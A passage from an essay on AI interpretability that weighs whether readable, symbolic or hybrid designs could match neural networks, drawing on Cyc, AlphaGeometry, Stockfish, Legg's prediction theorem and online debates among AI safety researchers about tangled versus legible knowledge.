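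This defence could also make the forecast impossible to refute, because any success would count as proof that a network had formed lucid concepts. A fair test would be to measure how separable different models' concepts are, using edits like those of McCoy and colleagues, and then check whether models with more separable concepts keep improving on complex problems after others stall. Until someone does this, the unconditional forecast looks wrong and the conditional one is undecided.

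Today's networks fit his worries best on reliability. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, November 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right every time across repeated tries and close variants of each question. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text.

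Small random slips could explain some of the drop. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets five tries in a row right about 86% of the time. Kelly and colleagues also built the exam from questions that some model had already got wrong, so it overstates how often models fail at easy tasks in general. Still, the range and difficulty of tasks AI can do have grown faster than its consistency. AI can now refute a famous hypothesis, yet models in this test misread pictures that people find easy, so AI is still less consistent than a competent adult.

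### Systems that combine both

Minsky wanted to combine networks and logic because he thought hard problems need several kinds of representation at once, so that when one method gets stuck, another can take over. Many of the best current systems combine a learned network with a readable part. Asking what such a system could do without the network helps show which part its ability comes from.

AlphaGeometry, which Trinh and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2024, solves geometry problems from mathematical olympiads. A hand-written program deduces everything it can from the diagram. If that isn't enough, a language model suggests an extra point or line, and the program tries again. On 30 problems, the hand-written program solved 14 alone, 18 with rules that people wrote for adding points, and 25 with the language model. Sinha and colleagues then came close to this mixed design with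 a readable one that uses no network. It combines the hand-written program with an algebraic method from the 1970s, and it solved 21 of the problems.

| System | Readable part | Learned part | What remains without the learned part |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGeometry | Rules of deduction | Suggests extra points and lines | 14 of 30 problems, or 21 with another symbolic method |
| Stockfish, a chess program | Search through possible moves | Scores each position | Earlier versions with hand-written scoring, which still beat any person |
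| Language model with a proof checker | The proof and the checker | Finds the proof | A checker with nothing to check |
| Language model that writes code | The finished program | Writes the program | A program that does one job |

Chess engine Stockfish's developers added a small neural network in 2020 because it scored positions better than their own formulas, and they removed the last of those formulas in 2023. The engine's search is still hand-written and readable, and it is powerful by itself because chess has exact rules and a definite winner.

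Another way to divide the work is for a network to find a proof and a small program to check it. In a language such as Lean, the program verifies that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis came with a proof checked in Lean, according to Fortnow. Readers don't have to trust the network that found the proof and need to check only that the formal statement matches the intended claim.

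Checking the proof makes the result trustworthy, but the network that found it remains as opaque as before. The proof does not show why the network tried one idea before another, or what else it would do. Checking also requires a precise definition of success, which exists for theorems but not for something like good advice for a grieving friend.

Tools also improve reliability. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) found that models with tools lose less accuracy as problems need more nested steps, probably because a program reliably keeps track of each step in a long calculation. The network still controls when to use the tool and whether to accept the answer, and in the experiment with the rigged calculator, Claude rejected the calculator's answer.

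Adding symbolic reasoning to a neural network is not enough by itself. *ClassicLogic* (2026) used classic puzzle games to test such systems. The systems followed fixed rules very well but failed badly when they had to combine familiar procedures into new plans.

Minsky's advice to combine methods has therefore held up better than his forecast. He expected designers to assemble a mind from many specialised parts and specify how they connect. In the broadest current systems, one large network instead handles most tasks itself and calls on readable tools for jobs that have exact rules, and these systems would lose most of their breadth without the network.

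### From "none has" to "none can"

Every attempt so far to build broad intelligence from readable parts has failed. The more likely those attempts were to succeed if success was possible, the stronger the evidence that future attempts will fail too.

Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that a readable general intelligence is possible. If it were possible, and there was a 90% chance that somebody would have built it by now, the failures should lower that person's estimate to 9%. If the chance was only 20%, they should lower it to 44%.

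Something closer to the first figure seems right for intelligence made of rules that people enter by hand. Cyc had four decades, a consistent plan and able staff. Expert systems attracted an industry, and in 1982 Japan began a ten-year national project to build computers for logical reasoning. Symbolic AI also received more money than neural networks for much of the field's early history.

Funding has since shifted from readable designs to learned networks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that training GPT-4 cost more than $100 million, which is over half of what the Cyc project spent in its lifetime. Networks also benefited from chips designed for video games, which happened to be good at multiplying large blocks of numbers. Part of the funding gap exists because investors saw that larger networks worked better and put more money into them. Cyc offered no similar evidence that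 ten times the money would produce a much better system. But because of the gap, nobody knows what a comparable effort on readable designs would achieve.

Designs that learn their own readable parts have been tested much less. Weight-sparse models are recent and small, and come from a single company's research team. The second calculation fits these designs better, and the lack of a success so far is weak evidence against them.

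The history of neural networks is the best reason not to infer too much from the failure of readable designs so far. Frank Rosenblatt demonstrated an early network in 1958, but in 1990 no network could match a good symbolic program at planning or chess, and an observer could have concluded that none ever would. Networks mostly lacked computing power, data and some improvements in training. Readable designs might lack something similar, although nobody has identified what.

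1a3orn asks those who disagree to say what their view predicts, and one such prediction can now be tested. Cyc's staff each wrote about 60 assertions a day by hand, but language models can write and revise code far faster. Researchers could have the models build a large symbolic program, with people checking that it stays readable, then run it without them. If the program handled a wide range of unfamiliar tasks, it would refute the claim that neat designs cannot be general. If its rules began to conflict as XCON's did, despite almost unlimited labour to repair them, a lack of investment would no longer explain the failure.

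## Would any system that understands the world be hard to read?

A program that contained everything an educated adult knows would be very long, even if every line were clear. Some writers think neural networks are hard to read mostly because they contain so much knowledge. In their view, any system that knew as much would be about as hard to read, so building AI from other components would not help.

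### The argument from the subject matter

*Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* makes this argument alongside its argument from history. A network that classifies images builds up detectors for lines, curves, eyes and faces. Text covers far more than images, because people write about things that exist, things that might exist and things that couldn't. A system that predicts text well therefore has to represent a great deal about the world. 1a3orn predicts that any machine-learning model that matches a transformer's perplexity will also be very hard to interpret at first. (Perplexity measures uncertainty about the next token. A model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.)

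1a3orn doesn't expect the difficulty to be permanent. The essay compares a network's weights to Tycho Brahe's tables of astronomical observations, which helped Kepler discover the laws of planetary motion. One commenter finds the comparison weak because engineers could choose an AI design that is easier to understand, while nobody could change the system Brahe recorded.

A fair test of 1a3orn's claim would keep the subject and the performance the same and vary only the structure. Gao and colleagues came close to this when they found much smaller circuits in weight-sparse models than in equally capable dense ones. Of the two networks that drew the same skull, one was also much easier to read than the other. So structure affects how readable a network is, at least in small networks. A commenter who shares 1a3orn's doubts about readable alternatives similarly argued that superposition and other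 oddities of networks add their own difficulties. 1a3orn agreed that the essay had said too little about them.

The complexity of the world could still set a minimum size for any system that understands it. *Constructability* (Segerie and Gédéon, 2024) roughly estimates how large a readable system would be. A person who learned one concept a minute for 20 years would learn about 10 million. At ten lines of code each, those concepts would take 100 million lines, which the paper says is about the size of Apple's macOS. Someone reading a line a second during working hours would need about 14 years to read it all, but a team could divide the work. The estimate's weak point is the assumption of ten lines per concept, which might be enough to explain what a mortgage is but probably not what a dog looks like.

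### Written in or learned?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, put the argument as a dilemma in a comment on Cole Wyeth's *Glass box learners want to be black box* (2025). Suppose someone builds a readable AI. If its source code contains facts such as "tires are usually black", the code will be extremely complicated, because the world is complicated. If it doesn't, the code must define a learning algorithm that discovers such facts. That algorithm might be simple and readable, but so was the one that produced GPT-3, and Yudkowsky has always considered GPT-3 inscrutable.

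Yudkowsky has said more about what is wrong with current methods than about what should replace them. According to MinibearRex's summary of his 2008 essay *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, he thinks people often mistakenly try to create an intelligence without understanding what intelligence is. *Resources for Chapter 2*, a web page for the book he wrote with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, contrasts handcrafted software with modern AI, which developers grow. In a podcast interview quoted by a commenter on *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, he said that GPT-4 had gone further than he expected transformers to go. His mistake was about what networks could do, so it leaves open whether people can make them safe.

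None of these statements commits him to typing in facts by hand. Byrnes and Wyeth both say they don't know what design he had in mind.

One way out of the dilemma is to accept that the code will be long. A commenter on 1a3orn's essay imagines a version of ChatGPT that skilled programmers wrote in Python, with a chess engine, an algebra package, a rhyme checker and a giant list of facts. If someone changed "Penguins live in Antarctica" to "Penguins live in Canada", penguins would start appearing in its poems about Canada. In this story, at least, a program can have broad abilities and still store its beliefs separately. But the programmers would have to make sure that the program's other assumptions about penguins, such as what hunts them, came from that entry or changed with it.

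Segerie and Gédéon want language models to write such programs, one small change at a time, while people and automatic tests review each change. They point out that before the chess program Stockfish used a neural network, it gained more than 700 rating points while its code stayed about the same length. Chess is a favourable case, because a program can get better at it without needing any new facts about the world. In their own small test, they built a readable flower detector, though it still used tiny neural networks trained to recognise parts such as petals. It was 76% accurate, compared with 92% for an ordinary network and 50% for guessing.

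The other option is a learning algorithm that stores what it learns in a known format. In *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need*, the AI safety researcher Thane Ruthenis suggests that an advanced AI's model of the world might form a separate module, with many concepts stored in one consistent format. People could then work out the format once and use it to read the whole module, much as someone who understands one card in a library catalogue can read the rest. An engineer could look up the fact about tires among billions of entries, even though nobody had typed it in.

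Byrnes's dilemma doesn't rule this out. GPT-3 shows that a simple learning algorithm can produce an unreadable result, but it doesn't show that every learning algorithm must. Byrnes allows that learning could work in a more legible way. However, nobody has built a learner like this with anything near the breadth of a language model. A known format also shows only how the entries fit together, not what they are about.

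### What a label guarantees

The AI safety researcher John Wentworth (2022) argues in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* that this limitation affects every readable-looking design. His example is a small causal diagram of the kind the computer scientist Judea Pearl popularized. The season affects both the rain and the use of a sprinkler, either of which can wet the pavement, and a wet pavement is slippery. The diagram looks easy to interpret only because its five variables have meaningful names. The same mathematics could describe how the season affects room temperature and exercise, how these affect sleep, and how sleep affects the next day's work. If random strings replaced the names, a program using the diagram would behave the same, but a reader couldn't tell what it was about.

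For Wentworth, interpretability means connecting a system's internal variables to things in the world. Labelling a variable "tree" doesn't show that it tracks trees, and neither does guessing that a neuron tracks them. Labels can also mislead, as they would if an insurer's program had a learned variable called "careful driver" that actually tracked the age of the car. Wentworth suggests that we may be lucky that neural networks are winning, because nobody can mistake an unlabelled neuron for one they understand.

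Byrnes agrees with the main point but thinks the title goes too far. If one method solves a problem with five unlabelled variables and a network needs 5,000, the first is clearly easier to interpret. But if the numbers are a trillion and a quadrillion, people probably can't interpret either.

Wentworth's argument is about meaning, which is a separate problem from tangling. Even if every name in the pavement diagram were a random string, an engineer could cut the link from the sprinkler to the pavement without changing the effect of the rain. In the onion network, a person could know which animal or tool each input stood for and still be unable to change only the chimpanzee's answer. To read and correct a belief, an engineer needs the parts to be separate and needs to know what they mean. Separate parts also make the meanings easier to find, because a part with one job is easier to identify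 by watching when it is active.

### A proof that good predictors must be complex

The argument from the subject matter relies on intuition about how much there is to know. Shane Legg (2006) proved a similar-sounding result in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* He considered endless sequences of 0s and 1s. A predictor is a program that reads the digits so far and guesses the next one, and it learns the sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. The complexity of a sequence, written *K*, is the length of the shortest program that prints it. The complexity of a predictor, also written *K*, is the length of the shortest program that makes the same predictions. The sequence 1, 0, 1, 0, … has low complexity because a very short program can print it.

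Legg's theorem is that if a predictor *p* can learn every computable sequence with a complexity of at most *n*, then

*K*(*p*) > *n* − *c*,

where *c* is a constant that doesn't depend on *n* or *p*. A predictor that can learn all sequences up to a high level of complexity must itself be about that complex.

The proof constructs a sequence that defeats the predictor, by always choosing the digit that the predictor does not guess. Suppose a predictor guesses 0 at the start and then repeats the last digit it saw. The sequence 1, 0, 1, 0, … makes it wrong every time. A better predictor copies the digit two places back, after guessing 0 for the first two. It learns 1, 0, 1, 0, … but is wrong about every digit of 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, …

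A program that generates the defeating sequence needs only a copy of the predictor and a few fixed instructions for reversing each guess, so the sequence's complexity is at most *K*(*p*) + *c*. The predictor never learns this sequence. If it can learn every sequence of complexity up to *n*, this one must be more complex than *n*. *K*(*p*) + *c* is therefore greater than *n*, even if the predictor has unlimited computing time and data.

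Wyeth uses the theorem to explain why we may not get an elegant, readable AI. The algorithm that trains a transformer is fairly simple, but people rarely care how well it predicts during training. They care about the finished language model, which can learn many things from a prompt and is very complicated. Wyeth thinks a short algorithm for intelligence probably exists, but expects it to learn and modify itself until it looks like noise.

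The theorem supports this less than it seems to. It applies only to predictors that can learn every sequence up to some complexity, including sequences designed to defeat simpler predictors, but an AI only has to predict the world it is in. A simple predictor can also learn some extremely complex sequences. For example, one that always guesses 0 will eventually be right about any sequence that ends in endless zeros, however complicated its beginning.

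Legg also shows that the sequences that require complex predictors are practically impossible to compute. One short predictor can learn every sequence that some program generates fast enough to reach the *n*th digit in fewer than 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps. It tries all programs up to a certain length and predicts using one that fits the digits so far. After 100 digits, it would have to try more than 10<sup>30</sup> programs, so nobody could use it. But its existence suggests that practical systems store so much knowledge mainly because working everything out afresh would take too much computation. Legg notes that similar theorems hold for measures of complexity that count computing time. By those measures, however, a short, readable program can be complex just because it is slow.

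### Complex but readable

Even where the theorem applies, complexity in Legg's sense means only length. A commenter raised the theorem as an objection to Ruthenis's plans for a readable AI. Ruthenis replied that Wikipedia is also far too complex for anyone to hold in mind, but people can use it because they can find the part they need.

Legg's own mathematics contains another example, a predictor that can learn every sequence up to complexity *n* and is only slightly longer than the theorem requires. Nearly all of its length is a single stored number, the count of programs up to a certain length that never stop producing digits. The rest is a short procedure. A reader would know exactly what the number meant, though not how to check it. Wyeth also cites Blum's speedup theorem, which shows that for some problems a faster program always exists. The faster programs gain their speed by storing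 answers in a table, as a commenter explains, and such a table can be extremely long without being tangled.

The comparison with Wikipedia is limited, though, because Wikipedia's readers do the reasoning, while an AI has to combine facts by itself. Someone could understand every article and still not foresee what an AI would conclude from all of them.

Wyeth also argues from compression. A fully compressed file looks like noise, because any visible pattern would allow further compression. If understanding something means compressing it, deep understanding should look like noise from the outside.

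Ruthenis (2025), in *Research Agenda*, draws almost the opposite conclusion from compression. The shortest description of the world would never repeat itself. If a list of 500 dog breeds records four legs for every breed, recording this once for dogs in general makes the list shorter and easier to correct. Compression should therefore remove fracture. But it could also remove names, comments and anything else that helps a reader, and Ruthenis expects some of this. He proposes to measure length in a language that people can read, such as Python, so that a large block of unexplained numbers would add a lot to the length. This will work only if the readable description of a thing is shorter than the unreadable one. If the shortest way to recognise a face in Python is to list the weights of a small neural network, compression will keep the network.

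Today's networks are far from fully compressed. When Do and colleagues removed most of the skull network's weights, the network became more orderly, so some of its original disorder was not due to the complexity of skulls.

### If interpretability succeeds

Ruthenis raised a different objection in the comments on *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*. Interpretability research assumes that people can translate a network into a more abstract, readable form. A complete translation would be a readable system with the network's abilities, much like the rule-based programs of older AI. He argues that it makes little sense to expect interpretability to succeed while denying that readable designs could ever work.

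1a3orn replied that a system can exist in some form without anyone being able to discover it in that form. Any network whose units have a cut-off at zero can be converted into an equivalent decision tree, a long series of yes-or-no questions. But for many tasks, a method that searched directly for the tree might not finish before "the continents collide and the sun cools". The tree might also be unreadable as a whole, even though each question would be clear. A network with 300 such units can have up to 2<sup>300</sup> patterns of active and inactive units, and a tree with a branch for each would have about 10<sup>90</sup> branches, too many for anyone to follow.

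Ruthenis answered that a good interpretation recovers the algorithm that training found, not just any equivalent system. Training found it with a known amount of computing, so the search can't be hopelessly long, and people who understood the subject might need fewer steps. This is a fair reply to the decision tree, but it depends on the algorithm having a compact, readable description, which is the point in dispute. His objection refutes anyone who believes both that networks are fully interpretable and that no readable system could match them. It has less force against someone who expects interpretability to stay partial, as it is now.

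If the readable version exists but only a network can find it, the obvious plan is to train a network first and translate it afterwards. Ruthenis's agenda allows this, because he wants any process that ends by producing a symbolic model of the world. He doesn't want the system to learn by symbolic methods, which he thinks have failed because the space of possible programs is hard to search. Wyeth doubts that he will succeed, because the plan seems to require a revolution in program induction, the automatic writing of programs from data. *General agents need world models* (2025) offers some encouragement. It proves that a sufficiently general agent must have learned a model of its environment, and gives algorithms for extracting that model. But the extracted model may predict well without showing how the agent stores it.

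Ruthenis also argues that people already have readable models of the world. They understand a body in terms of organs, tissues and cells, and can think about one level at a time. But most people can't explain how they recognise a face or balance a bicycle. Ruthenis accepts that some human concepts may resist full analysis, and says it would be enough for a machine's model to be as clear to us as our own. That standard is lower than being able to read every belief, and probably more realistic.

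### A readable core

An engineer may not need to read the whole system. One commenter on 1a3orn's essay thinks an AI's policy, the part that chooses its actions, could be readable even if its model of the world were hard to read. Ruthenis expects the policy to be much simpler than the world model. Current language models don't separate the two, because the same network holds both their knowledge and their ways of deciding.

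Separating the two would help, but a readable rule can still depend on a concept that is hard to read. Suppose a hospital robot follows the rule "never give a patient a drug that the patient has refused". Anyone can read that rule, but the robot's world model has to determine what counts as refusing, and it might miss a patient who shakes her head. An engineer would therefore still have to check the concepts that the rules mention, though there might be a few hundred of these instead of millions. Wyeth adds that designing a system with a simple goal doesn't guarantee that the finished system will have one. Developers train a language model to predict the next token, but that objective doesn't fully describe the finished model's goals.

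Another approach is to restrict how people build the system. Engineers who need secure software usually limit what programmers may write, because securing an arbitrary program afterwards is much harder. A commenter on *Constructability* cites coding rules from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which require almost every loop to have a maximum number of repetitions that a checking tool can confirm. This guarantees that those loops end, whereas no method can determine for every possible program whether it will stop.

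The builder then tries to ensure that training can produce only systems with certain properties, instead of trying to understand whatever it produces. Weight-sparse training takes a similar approach, but it requires a lot of computation. A restriction guarantees only what it covers, however. For example, a program whose loops all end can still steal passwords. The same commenter mentions the Underhanded C Contest, whose entrants hide malicious behaviour in code that looks innocent, so reviewers can read every line and still miss what it does.

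### Size and tangling

The arguments from subject matter and from Legg's theorem are about how much a knowledgeable system has to contain. Tangling is about how much of that content a person has to examine to understand or change one part. Two systems could be equally long and contain 10 million concepts each, yet differ greatly in how tangled they are. In the first, each concept directly affects 20 others, so an engineer who edits a concept has 20 direct effects to check. In the second, every concept shares weights with all the rest, so the engineer has nearly 10 million to check.

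Size is still a problem in the tidier system. If each concept has 20 links, a change can travel along 3.2 million paths in five steps. But an engineer can follow those paths one link at a time, and many of the changes along them should happen. For example, if the hotel was closed, the butler slept elsewhere. Size can also encourage tangling, because a network with more features than neurons can fit them in by using the same neurons for several features. How strongly size encourages tangling depends on how many neurons the designer provides as well as on how much there is to know.

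To show that tangling is unavoidable, someone would have to prove that accurate prediction requires each concept to directly affect many unrelated ones. Legg's theorem sets a minimum length for some predictors, but no minimum for the number of such connections.
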